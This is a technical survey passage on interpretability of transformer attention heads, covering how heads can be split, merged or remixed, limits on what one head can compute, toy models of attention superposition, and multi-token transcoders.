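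They also measured a lower bound on the error from merging two heads in a version of GPT-2. They compared two first-layer heads, reading a fixed prefix of 16 tokens, with a single head whose keys and values take up the same memory. A softmax over 16 entries can vary its output in at most 15 independent directions, while two separate patterns over 16 tokens allow up to 30. Averaged over 64 texts, this difference alone forces an error of at least 2.5 percent in the two heads' combined outputs. The best single head could have a larger error, but the lower bound is small enough that an approximate merger might sometimes be acceptable.

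### Splitting and merging heads

One head can also be rewritten as several. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, split a head into two that share its QK matrix, one with α times the original OV matrix and the other with 1 − α times it, where α can be any number. With α = 3, one piece has three times the original effect and the other has minus two times. Together they do what the original head did, but removing either piece would cause a large change.

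More generally, one can split the OV matrix into any parts that add up to it. A head that uses one attention pattern to move both the gender and the number of a noun is equivalent to two heads with that same pattern, one moving gender and the other moving number. Whether such a head counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on how one counts heads. The uniqueness theorem avoids this ambiguity by requiring heads to have different QK matrices, which amounts to counting attention patterns.

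Conversely, heads with the same QK matrix can be merged into one. Merging two heads of width 64 can produce an OV matrix of rank 128, so the merged head may need to be wider than the originals. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) describes an extreme case in which heads become infinitely wide. All heads in a layer then start with identical attention matrices and receive identical updates, so the layer behaves like a single head throughout training. This suggests that heads of ordinary width differ partly because they start with different random weights.

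Theus and colleagues aligned separately trained models, including models of different widths, using the freedom to split heads along with reorderings and rotations of the residual stream. They found straight paths with little or no rise in loss between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. This makes it more plausible that the method in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* failed on whole models only because it missed a better alignment, although the two papers did not compare the same models.

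Because the heads' outputs are added together, the units can even overlap. *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads* (2020) rewrites a layer as h units, each containing all the heads but one. Every head then appears in h − 1 units, so dividing the total by h − 1 restores the original output. A layer with eight heads becomes eight units of seven heads, and any two units share six heads.

### Mixing heads after the softmax

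Once the layer has computed its attention patterns, the rest of the calculation is linear in them, so one can remix the heads as in linear attention. Write b_1 and b_2 for x B_1 and x B_2. Then

P_1 b_1 + P_2 b_2 = ½(P_1 + P_2)(b_1 + b_2) + ½(P_1 − P_2)(b_1 − b_2)

The layer is now a sum of two contributions, one from the heads' average pattern and one from the difference between their patterns. In the earlier example, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the difference is about (0.76, −0.76). The difference compares the two tokens by subtracting information at one from information at the other.

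No softmax can produce P_1 − P_2, because the rows of this difference sum to zero and contain negative numbers wherever the patterns differ. The average is a valid attention pattern on any one text. But if the two QK matrices differ, no single QK matrix can produce the average on every text. Subtracting such a head from the original two would give a layer of distinct heads that cancel, which the theorem of Tran and colleagues rules out. The remixed layer therefore still needs both original softmaxes. As in linear attention, the new OV matrices may also have too high a rank for the original head width.

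Sometimes the combinations are still the simpler description. Suppose B_1 = U + W and B_2 = U − W, where U and W each have rank one and write in different directions. The layer then computes

(P_1 + P_2) x U + (P_1 − P_2) x W

Each head has an OV matrix of rank two and takes part in both behaviours. Each behaviour, described as a combination of heads, moves a single piece of information. An analyst who looked at the heads separately would find two polysemantic heads rather than two simple behaviours, each spread over both heads.

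Anthropic had this kind of structure in mind when it defined attentional features as linear combinations of heads. The identity shows that such features are possible, but it is not evidence that they exist, because it holds for any two heads. It also allows infinitely many other combinations. The evidence has to come from trained models, as in Jermyn and colleagues' comparison, where some of the learned combinations had negative weights.

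### What one head can compute

The number of heads matters partly because one head cannot always do what several can. Elhage and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV matrix receives information only from "keep" and so can't favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Two heads can avoid the error if one attends to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at".

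*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) works out the limit exactly for a small model. The model reads n bits and answers yes or no at a final position with a fixed query, using one attention layer, no neurons, and a linear rule that turns the layer's output into an answer. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found the main theorems in about nine and a half hours, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

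Before normalization, the attention weight on each bit has one value if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1, so it is a linear function of the bit. The same goes for the weight multiplied by the value. With all the bits in a vector x, a head therefore contributes

(a·x + b) / (c·x + d)

to the score that determines the answer. The denominator is always positive. If there is only one head, multiplying the score by the denominator leaves its sign unchanged and turns the rule into a linear inequality in the bits. A single head can therefore compute exactly those functions that amount to a weighted vote with a threshold. It cannot compute whether exactly one of two bits is on, however wide it is. Two heads can, for instance if one detects that at least one bit is on, the other detects that both are, and the model subtracts the second result from the first.

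The question came from a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition. A linear readout recovered parity (whether a number is odd or even) only weakly from individual heads, but almost perfectly from their combined output. Viswanathan and colleagues see their theorem as a structural reason for this difference.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, extend the result to an exact hierarchy in which k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. To show that k + 1 bits are too many, the score of a k-head model is written as a sum of k fractions and multiplied by all the denominators. Every term in the result is a product of k factors, each of which depends on at most one bit, so with k + 1 bits every term is missing at least one. The expression is then summed over all inputs, with a plus sign for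 even parity and a minus sign for odd. The total is zero, because changing a term's missing bit reverses the sign but not the term. If the model computed parity correctly, the total could not be zero, because the sign of the expression would match the parity sign on every input.

Extra width or numerical precision cannot make up for a missing head here, so the number of heads limits what the layer can compute. But the result also shows that some behaviours have to be distributed across heads. No linear rule can read the parity of two or more bits from the output of any single head in such a layer, so it would be a mistake to look for a "parity head".

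The number of heads needed depends on what comes after attention. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, allow a polynomial readout instead of a linear one, and show that the polynomial's degree times the number of heads must be at least n to compute the parity of n bits. One head is enough if the polynomial has degree n. Real transformers follow attention with neurons and further layers, so the theorem about linear readouts doesn't imply that they need as many heads.

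Hsu and Xu also consider finding both the smallest and the largest number in a list, again with linear readouts. Weights that increase with the numbers help find the maximum, and weights that decrease help find the minimum. Any assignment of weights to a long range of numbers contains a long subsequence that steadily rises, which makes the minimum hard to find, or steadily falls, which makes the maximum hard to find. The value vectors must then supply the information that the weights don't. A single head's width, multiplied by roughly the number of bits per entry, must grow at least like the square root of the range or like the length of the list, whichever is smaller. With two heads, the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the range.

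*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a one-layer transformer that includes neurons. The tasks it studies combine D separate minima taken over a sequence. D heads are enough for an efficient approximation, but with fewer heads and bounded weights, the number of parameters needed can grow exponentially with sequence length. The exception is a single head wide enough to copy the whole sequence into one vector, so that the neurons can do the rest of the computation.

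In an experiment with four separate maxima, models with fewer than four heads made larger errors on longer sequences, but this effect largely disappeared with four or more heads. The result was similar with total width held roughly constant. The researchers found the same kind of change at about 12 heads for text retrieval and 10 for image classification. Those two results are weaker because each added head also made the model wider, and nobody knew the tasks' D in advance.

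### Heads side by side or in sequence

The lower bounds concern heads in one layer, but a model can also use its heads one after another. Liu, Liu and Han (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*, kept the total number of heads the same and put each one in its own layer. For example, they turned a model with 24 layers of 16 heads into one with 384 single-head layers and nearly the same number of parameters.

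| Model and test | Several heads per layer | One head per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Translation from English to German (BLEU score) | 27.90 | 28.40 |
| BERT-base, judging whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| BERT-large, same test (accuracy) | 86.3% | 87.7% |

The deep models did better in all three comparisons but were harder to train. Two of the three failed to converge until the researchers used a special method for choosing the starting weights, and the deep translation model took about twice as long per step. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of putting many heads in a layer is stable training.

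In this comparison, the researchers also divided each layer of neurons into narrower layers, so some of the improvement may come from having more layers of neurons in sequence rather than from the change to attention. Still, a model evidently doesn't need several heads in the same layer to attend to several places. The experiment regroups the heads but leaves each one intact, so it is stronger evidence against the layer as a natural unit than against the head.

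### Designs that share or mix heads

An ordinary head has its own query, key, value and output matrices and its own softmax, but heads can share some of these parts. In grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix, so a layer might have 32 query matrices but eight key matrices and eight value matrices. That layer has 32 heads if we count attention patterns, and eight if we count value matrices, which determine what information heads can read. If every head has its own group, this is ordinary attention. If all heads are in one group, it is multi-query attention.

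Heads can share all their keys and values and still have separate attention patterns. The d heads in the example of Usami and colleagues can all read the same two keys and values, and a single softmax would still need 2ᵈ entries to replace them. Hayase and Karakida studied layers with random weights in the limit of long texts and wide heads. They found that, with the number and width of heads fixed, sharing keys and values between heads did not change the limiting distribution of strengths among the directions in the layer's output. Separate queries are enough to produce that distribution when the weights are random, but training could still make sharing matter.

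Talking-heads attention, which Noam Shazeer and colleagues proposed in 2020, mixes the heads instead. It replaces each table of scores with a learned combination of all the heads' tables, applies the softmax, and then combines the resulting patterns before applying them to the values. The layer still computes a sum of ordinary heads, one for each softmax. Their QK and OV matrices are mixtures of the original ones, as in the remixing of linear attention, except that the second set of coefficients need not undo the first. These matrices can have a much higher rank than the original head width allows. Since the theorem of Tran and colleagues has no limit on rank, the heads are as distinct as ordinary ones whenever their QK matrices differ. The mixing weakens the fixed link between a query-key pair and a value-output pair by an amount that depends on the coefficients, which can range from nearly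 zero between different heads to an even blend.

Multi-token attention, which Olga Golovneva and colleagues introduced in 2025, also mixes heads in small groups. It combines the scores of neighbouring positions too, so a head can find a place where two words occur close together. The score between two positions then depends on the tokens around them, so a single QK matrix applied to the two tokens no longer determines it. A researcher studying such a model head by head would first have to decide whether "head" means a set of queries and keys, a softmax or a set of values.

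## Toy models trained to show when behaviours spread over heads

Researchers have used toy models, small networks trained on artificial data, to find out how training divides a computation between heads. If a toy model spreads one behaviour over several heads, training can produce that outcome, and researchers can change the task to see what the outcome depends on. Toy models can't show how often language models do the same, because nobody knows how closely ordinary text resembles the artificial tasks.

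### Rules that one head cannot keep apart

In May 2023, Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance. A skip-trigram is a rule such as 0 … 1 → 4, meaning that 4 follows 1 if 0 appeared anywhere earlier. The maps from tokens to vectors and from vectors to predictions were trivial, so the heads had to learn the rules.

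The researchers chose rules that conflict in the same way as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Two such rules are 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. If a head attends to 0 from both 1 and 2, and raises the score of 4 after 1, it also raises it after 2, because the position of 0 comes earlier and contains no information about the token that will later attend to it. Anthropic calls such rules OV-incoherent.

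When the data contained more conflicting rules than the model had heads, the model encoded each rule in at least two heads. Studying one head by itself would have given a wrong idea of what the model did, because one head could raise the score of a token that another lowered. The researchers called this attention superposition, although they did not yet know the model's algorithm. They asked readers to treat the result like preliminary work that a colleague might show at a lab meeting.

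### Two heads that implement a condition

By July Anthropic had worked out the algorithm in a simpler model with two heads. Head 0 always attends to the current token and raises the score of the token that would complete a skip-trigram (4 after 1, or 5 after 2). Head 1 attends to token 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the negative of head 0's output. When token 0 is absent, the two outputs cancel and the model gives every token the same probability, which is correct because the rest of the data is random.

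Two heads can handle many skip-trigrams this way without any error if all the rules begin with the same token. Comparing the number of rules with the number of heads was therefore misleading, because even for twenty such rules the layer needs only a table of what follows each token and one condition for using it. Sometimes one head is enough. Head 0's output depends only on the current token, so in a transformer with learned embeddings the direct path from that token's vector to the prediction could supply it, and head 1 could do the rest.

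The trained models were less tidy than this algorithm. Their two heads divided the skip-trigrams between them, possibly because the raising and cancelling can be assigned separately for each current token. If head 0 raises the score and head 1 cancels it when the current token is 1, the heads can still swap roles when it is 2, because different tokens have different queries and values. With five skip-trigrams, this gives 2⁵ = 32 solutions with the same output, as long as the heads are wide enough. One head does all the raising and the other all the cancelling in only two of these solutions, and nothing in the training data favours those two.

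Anthropic came to doubt its own label once it understood the algorithm. The heads do share the computation, but the layer has more behaviours than heads only if each skip-trigram counts as a separate behaviour.

### Naming a pair of tokens

Another two-head model, also from 2023, removes this conflict by keeping the reading token fixed. Each sequence contains two signal tokens, drawn from 1 to 4, among several noise tokens. When the model reaches the token 0, it must identify the pair. Order doesn't matter and a token can occur twice, so there are ten possible answers. The model's designers called the problem OV-coherent. They expected it to force the heads to cooperate, because what a head should write after seeing one signal token depends on the other signal token.

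With two heads of width five and no neurons, the model reached perfect accuracy. Each head had a strict ranking of the tokens and attended to the highest-ranked one present. One head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1 and the other's was the reverse, so together they always attended to both signal tokens.

Suppose the pair is 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if there had been one, so the other token must be 1, 3 or 4, and the head raises the scores of {1,3}, {3,3} and {3,4}. The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, and raises the scores of {2,4}, {3,4} and {4,4}. {3,4} is the only pair whose score both heads raise. A head can therefore convey information about tokens it does not attend to, so it would be incomplete to describe it here as copying information from the attended position.

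The objection to this model is that one head can do the whole task. The head can attend equally to both signal tokens, with each token adding 2 to the score of every pair that contains it, or 3 if the pair is that token twice. If the signal tokens are 3 and 4, the pair {3,4} scores 2 + 2 = 4, the pairs {3,3} and {4,4} score 3, and no other pair scores more than 2. If 3 occurs twice, {3,3} scores 6 and the next-highest pairs score 4. The head averages these numbers instead of adding them, which halves every score but doesn't change their order. Larger weights can then make the model as confident as necessary.

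This solution needs a head of width four, because the head must keep four tokens apart. Each head in the trained model had width five, so either could have solved the problem alone. Training still spread the computation across both heads, so an analyst can't infer from a distributed solution that the task required one. Two heads of width one also learned the task, by both attending to the same tokens to different degrees. Neither of these heads was wide enough for the simple solution, and sharing the work got around that limit.

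Counting the ten pairs is no better a way to count attentional features than counting skip-trigrams was. It would give the one-head solution ten features, even though that solution is a simple lookup followed by an average. Skip-trigrams describe attention poorly in general. The softmax makes the weight on each token depend on which other tokens are present, so even a one-layer model computes things that no list of separate skip-trigrams describes.

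### Giving the layer more heads

If a shortage of heads causes the spreading, a layer with more heads should be able to undo it. Researchers tested this on a one-layer model whose four heads had learned five conflicting skip-trigrams. Four of the skip-trigrams each depended on a single head, in that the model still made the right prediction whichever of the other heads the researchers switched off. The fifth needed all four heads.

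They then trained a new layer with eight heads to reproduce the old layer's outputs. Each new head had a gate for every pair of positions, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplied the attention weight. A penalty discouraged open gates in several heads for the same pair. The penalty was larger for two half-open gates than for one fully open gate, so it pushed the layer towards using one head at a time. After training, each of the five rules was encoded by a single head. The method also worked on two other trained models.

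The experiment shows that a layer whose rules don't overlap can produce nearly the same outputs. This is expected, because an ordinary head can implement one skip-trigram by itself. It attends from 1 to 0 if there is a 0, and otherwise to a token whose value vector is zero. But the algorithm that Anthropic found in July also produces the right outputs, with two heads instead of five. The layer can therefore be described as five separate rules, if we prefer little overlap, or as one conditional lookup, if we prefer few heads. Matching the outputs doesn't settle which description fits the original layer. The same problem arises when a replacement layer with many low-rank heads imitates a language model's attention layer, as in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers.

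### Five attentional features in two heads

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers avoided the problem of counting by building the attentional features themselves. They started with five heads that had fixed, random OV matrices with mostly zero entries. For each training example, they generated a random residual stream and a random attention pattern for each head, also mostly zeros. The target was the summed output of the five heads, with negative values replaced by zero.

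The toy model had to approximate this target with two heads. It learned only a table of ten mixing weights, two for each feature, and used the same table to combine five attention patterns into two and five OV matrices into two. Write P_i and B_i for the pattern and OV matrix of feature i, and m_i for its pair of mixing weights. Multiplying out the two mixed heads gives

sum over all i and j of (m_i · m_j) P_i x B_j

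The target, before the negative numbers are removed, is the sum of the five terms P_i x B_i. A perfect match would normally need m_i · m_i to be 1 for every feature and m_i · m_j to be 0 for every pair of different features. The five m's would then have to be perpendicular vectors of length one, but a plane has room for only two. When m_i · m_j is not 0 for two different features, the layer also moves feature j's information according to feature i's pattern, which is called interference. If five vectors of length one are equally spaced in the plane, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31 and the other pairs have −0.81.

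The same problem arose in the two-dimensional networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with the same dot products between features. So it makes sense that Anthropic found a very similar geometry when it plotted the five pairs of weights.

The researchers tended not to find signs of superposition unless the OV matrices were sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero. This is probably because a sparse OV matrix writes to only a few output coordinates, so interference between two features often falls where it does little harm. A dense matrix spreads the interference over every coordinate, and the model may then do better by dropping some features entirely than by representing them all.

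Of the toy models trained up to that point, this one comes closest to attention superposition in the strict sense, because it has more attentional features than heads. But it is also the least like a transformer. It receives attention patterns as input and has no queries, keys or softmax. Its mixed patterns can contain negative numbers and need not sum to one, so two real heads generally couldn't produce them. The model therefore shows that packing features into fewer heads can help if a layer can mix them this freely. Nobody has confirmed a natural example of attention superposition in a trained language model.

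### A behaviour that needs subtraction

In the models so far, researchers mostly had to work out after training why heads cooperated. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, predicted the cooperation from the data. They trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Theirs has three states and three tokens, and each state tends to emit a particular token. At every step the process moves to each of the two other states with probability x, and otherwise stays put.

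The best way to predict the next token is to track the probability of each hidden state and update it after every token. Each update starts from the result of the last, but an attention layer has to combine all the earlier tokens at once. According to the theory, the best it can do in this setting is to start from the long-run average and add a separate correction for each token.

The size of a correction depends on how long ago the token appeared, because the token is evidence about the state at that time and the process may have moved since. Each step multiplies the remaining evidence by 1 − 3x, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. If x is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so a token counts 0.55 as much after one step, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three. The trained models behaved almost exactly like this. Their attention weights fell exponentially with distance, regardless of which tokens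 the sequence contained, and the OV matrix mapped the three tokens to vectors pointing to the corners of a triangle.

If x is greater than 1/3, the eigenvalue is negative. When x is 0.45, for example, the process leaves its current state nine times out of ten, so evidence for a state one step ago is evidence against it now. After two steps the process has often returned to that state, so the evidence counts in its favour again. The corrections are multiplied by −0.35, 0.12, −0.04 and so on. Attention weights can't be negative, so no single head can produce this alternation.

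Models with one head learned an incomplete representation of the hidden states and made worse predictions. When Piotrowski and colleagues added a second head, the model converged to the predicted solution. The heads wrote in opposite directions, and subtracting one weighted pattern from the other gave the alternating sequence. In the ideal version of this solution, one head covers the even distances and the other covers the odd ones.

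There is only one behaviour here, so this is distributed computation without superposition. It requires only that an earlier token count with one sign at one distance and the opposite sign at another, which a softmax can achieve only by subtraction. It doesn't require conflicting rules or a shortage of width. However, the researchers report that the theory no longer matches the model exactly when the first layer has many heads, as it usually does in a language model. Their data also lets attention depend almost entirely on distance, while attention in language depends heavily on content.

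### Independent factors in the residual stream

The next step, in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), was to run five independent processes of this kind at once. Each process emits a hidden sub-token at every step, and the five sub-tokens together determine a single visible token. The model sees only an arbitrary number for each of the 432 combinations, with no indication that it has parts. A process built this way is called factored, and its component processes are called factors.

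A model could track the probability of every combination of hidden states, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Because the five factors are independent, it could instead track each one separately, using two dimensions per factor and ten in all. The four-layer transformers came close to this smaller number, with 11 dimensions accounting for 95 percent of the variation in the residual stream. The factors occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, so the model could change its representation of one without much affecting the others. This separation was already visible in the vectors for individual tokens, before any attention layer.

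Shai and colleagues also broke the independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. Tracking the factors separately then loses some information, but the models still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training, if at all. So transformers seem to be biased toward dividing this kind of information into parts. If they divided their attention the same way, we would expect each factor to have its own head or group of heads.

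### Sharing heads between independent factors

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that this expectation can fail. The factors have separate subspaces, and each factor's predictions need their own update, but the model can use the same heads to implement the updates for several factors.

The reason lies in what the task requires of the layer. Take an earlier token at distance n, and call the attention weight that head h gives it A_h(n). The head's OV matrix writes some vector in response, and part of that vector lies in the subspace of factor f. In the simplest case, every head writes in the same direction within this subspace, up to a positive or negative strength b_hf. If the eigenvalue for the factor is λ_f, then the correct update requires

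b_1f A_1(n) + b_2f A_2(n) + … + b_hf A_h(n) = λ_f to the power n

up to a constant factor, at every distance. There is one such condition for each factor. None of them mentions an individual head except as part of the sum, so any set of patterns and strengths that gives the right totals will produce the same predictions.

Suppose that factor F has an eigenvalue of 0.5 and factor G has −0.5. Two heads can serve both:

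| Distance | Head 1 | Head 2 | Factor F: head 1 + head 2 | Factor G: head 2 − head 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The rest of each head's attention goes to the current token. Head 1 writes in the positive direction for F and the negative direction for G, while head 2 writes in the positive direction for both. Each head alone is polysemantic and seems to skip every other token for no reason, but the sums of their outputs are exactly right for both factors.

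With only two heads, factor F must share at least one with factor G, because G needs both heads to perform subtraction. A third head would let F have its own head and G have a pair, but the conditions don't force the model to divide the heads that way. If both factors had an eigenvalue of 0.5, one head could serve both with a single pattern by writing into both subspaces at once.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports heads that specialise in one factor, heads that combine with others to implement one factor, and heads that contribute to several. Which arrangement appears depends on the eigenvalues, the number of heads and the course of training. This qualifies the argument that behaviours compete when they share a head. They compete only if they need different attention patterns and the layer's other heads cannot supply the right corrections.

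These models can divide the work among their heads in different ways, even though a layer's function provably determines its heads. Both can be true because the models only ever receive a few hundred different tokens at a limited number of positions, and two layers can agree on all of those inputs while differing on others. The head partition is therefore identifiable in principle, but we can learn little from it about how the learned computation divides.

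To recover structure that single heads don't show, the paper introduces *effective subspace attention*, a number for each pair of positions that combines the attention patterns with what the OV matrices write into one factor's subspace. In the simplest case, it is the left-hand side of the equation above. It is like an attention pattern for a factor rather than a head, except that it can be negative. In the example, it would show a steady decay for F and an alternating one for G, however the computation was divided among the heads. It can match the theory precisely even when individual heads look uninterpretable.

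This sharing is not superposition, because factors F and G have perpendicular subspaces and the layer can route both through the same heads without interference. Counting heads and behaviours is therefore not enough to detect superposition, even when the behaviours are known exactly. For example, a layer could carry ten independent updates through one head without compressing any part of the computation, if they all needed the same attention pattern.

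The method would be harder to apply to a language model. Computing the effective attention for each subspace requires knowing the subspaces, which the theory supplies in the controlled experiment. For text, a researcher would have to find them first, and a poor choice could make an orderly computation look disordered or the reverse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes components of query and key matrices that span every head. One would expect such components from this kind of sharing, but they could have other explanations.

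### How heads come to differ during training

If only the total matters, heads might stay similar or divide the work at random. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a model simple enough to follow mathematically throughout training. In each sequence, one token contains a signal and the rest are noise, and the model has to output the token with the signal. The signal is a random mixture of a few hidden directions shared by all sequences. Each head has one learned vector and scores each token by its dot product with that vector. The model applies a separate softmax for each head and averages the results. It has no OV matrices to learn.

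In a short first phase, all the heads move together towards the average signal. Then the model appears to make no progress for a while in distinguishing the other directions. Small differences in the heads' starting weights or in the random training samples grow until the heads suddenly diverge. The time this takes increases with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, the first phase took about one unit of training time and the heads began to separate after about ten units.

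After that, the heads learn the hidden directions one at a time, starting with the direction along which the signal varies most. Heads that initially go to the wrong side can later switch sides, so the heads end up evenly divided. Training therefore makes the heads in this model specialise, in the sense that they become different from one another.

With three hidden directions and eight heads, the heads learned the eight combinations of plus and minus, such as the first direction plus the second minus the third, rather than the individual directions. Each head therefore responded to all three. In the factored processes, the mixing comes from the OV matrices, which recombine the heads' patterns for each subspace. This model has no OV matrices, and the heads mix the directions in their scores.

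The result changes when Sagitova and colleagues replace the ordinary softmax with their proposed "Bayes-softmax", which divides each head's exponentiated scores by a total over all the heads instead of that head's own total. With this change, each of the eight heads tended to align with a single direction, positive or negative. The researchers saw the same contrast when they used images of handwritten digits instead of the artificial signal. Ordinary softmax heads each learned a blend of several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned recognizably different digits.

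If the signal can point in some direction or its opposite, a head that finds one will give the other its lowest score. With an ordinary softmax, that head's attention weights must still sum to one, so it puts them on noise tokens and adds that noise to the average. Scaling the head down doesn't solve the problem, because the same head is useful on other sequences. With the new rule's shared total, a head whose scores are all low receives almost no weight for that sequence. The model can then reach the lowest possible error if the signal has only finitely many values and there is a head for each of them.

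In both the theory and the factored experiments, heads need not match the independent parts of the data, even when those parts are simple and the researcher knows them. Some other solvable models gave different results. In earlier analyses of transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input, each head came to focus on a single direction or task, and redundant heads did no lasting harm. Sagitova and colleagues attribute the difference in redundancy to the choice of model. Their model has one layer, a query that doesn't depend on the sequence, and no output matrix or residual stream. A language model has the parts this model lacks, including value and output matrices that can filter out some of the noise, so it may benefit less from heads that can switch themselves off.

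## Language models rebuilt from learned attention features

To find out whether language models also spread behaviours over several heads, researchers train a substitute for one of a model's attention layers. The substitute is made of many simple units and is trained to match the layer's output with only a few of them active at a time. If a substitute whose units can combine heads needs fewer active units than one whose units are each confined to a single head, the layer probably spreads some of its behaviours over several heads.

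The approach comes from sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector of activations as a sum of a few feature directions from a long learned list. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present and sets most of these strengths to zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Researchers judge the outcome by the reconstruction error and the average number of active features, called L0. Allowing more active features usually reduces the error, so a fair comparison has to hold one of the two fixed.

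### A first attempt with many small heads

Jermyn and colleagues first tried an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original and learns to match its outputs. Each new head is supposed to be one attentional feature. The new layer could simply copy the original heads, so the researchers added a penalty for complicated ones:

(‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

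Here ‖W‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to be larger for matrices of higher rank.

β must be between 1/2 and 1 for the penalty to favor separate heads for unrelated rules but a single head for induction. Suppose one head implements n unrelated skip-trigrams, each using one direction of strength one in the QK matrix and another in the OV matrix. Both norms are n, so the head's penalty is n^(2β), while n separate heads would have a total penalty of n. Separate heads therefore have the lower penalty for any β above 1/2. With two skip-trigrams and β = 0.75, for example, the penalty is 2.83 for the shared head and 2 for separate ones. Now suppose an induction head uses a QK matrix of rank N to copy M kinds of information. Its penalty is (NM)^β. Splitting it into M heads, each with the whole QK matrix and one OV direction, would give a total penalty of M·N^β,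 which is higher for any β below 1.

Some heads in the trained replacement layers implemented particular skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers mostly blamed their training setup, which was hard to scale to large numbers of heads. They moved on to simpler experiments, including one that reused the original layer's attention patterns.

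### Multi-token transcoders

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but predicts a layer's output from its input. Ordinary transcoders replace layers of neurons and work at one position at a time. The multi-token transcoder, which Jermyn and colleagues described in April 2025, reads the residual stream at every position in a text and predicts what the attention layer will add. Each feature i works as follows:

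1. The encoder reads the residual stream at each position s and computes a strength a_i(s).
2. A head-loading vector gives the feature one weight for each head in the original layer, w_i1 to w_ih, and another, w_i0, for staying at the current position. These weights define the feature's own attention pattern, A_i = w_i0 I + w_i1 P_1 + … + w_ih P_h. The P's are the patterns that the original heads produce on this text, and I is a pattern in which each position reads only itself.
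3. The combined pattern moves the strengths, so that position t receives the sum of A_i(t, s) a_i(s) over all positions s.
4. The decoder multiplies this sum by the feature's output vector, and adds the result to those of the other features.

For example, suppose two heads put weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on an earlier word. A feature with loadings of 1 and 0.5 on these heads has a weight of 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 on that word. Loadings can also be negative, as in the toy model that packed five attentional features into two heads.

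Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders on an 18-layer transformer. Each transcoder covered a single layer and had 100,000 features. Many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. A common kind of feature attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do. The researchers don't know its purpose, but suggest it might detect changes from one token to the next.

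To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature could use only the head with its largest loading. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, and more often connected tokens with no obvious relation. They called these results a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

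But the loadings also show that the original heads still matter. Features that perform induction load mainly on heads already known as induction heads, and several of these features often have nearly identical loadings. Other groups of features with similar loadings track the current position within a sentence, seem to predict delimiters, or perform induction in code. Features with the same loadings share an attention pattern and use it to move different information, which is also how a head works. So these groups look like heads built from mixtures of the original heads.

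The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no typical size, however many groups the researchers asked the clustering algorithm to make. They had thought they might find many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. If group size reflects how many kinds of information a behaviour moves, the power law gives no support to the idea that a fixed head width is a natural size for attention behaviours.

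Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether the choices of where to attend and what to move belong together, as they do in a head. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, which learns nothing about movement between positions, and trained only the single-head movement and the decoder. These features were much harder to interpret than those of ordinary single-head transcoders. They fitted somewhat better than the ordinary features when few features were active and the error was high, but otherwise did no better or substantially worse. This favours units that pair an attention pattern with particular information, whether or not each unit belongs to one head.

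### What could explain the gap

The same gap could arise without superposition if several heads share a behaviour. Suppose three heads with somewhat different attention patterns all help to copy "Sally" from earlier in the text. A feature that can combine heads represents this once, but the single-head version may need three features with the same encoder and decoder directions. A factor of two to four is roughly what we would expect if a typical behaviour used two to four heads, even in a layer with more heads than it needs. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for distributed computation than for attention superposition.

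A feature's loading on a head also doesn't mean that the head writes that feature. The transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original layer but learns its own encoder and decoder in place of the OV matrices, so a feature can use a head's pattern to move information that the head itself never moves. If two heads attend similarly on most texts, training can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the error. Testing whether both heads are involved would require removing each from the model and checking whether the feature's effect shrinks accordingly.

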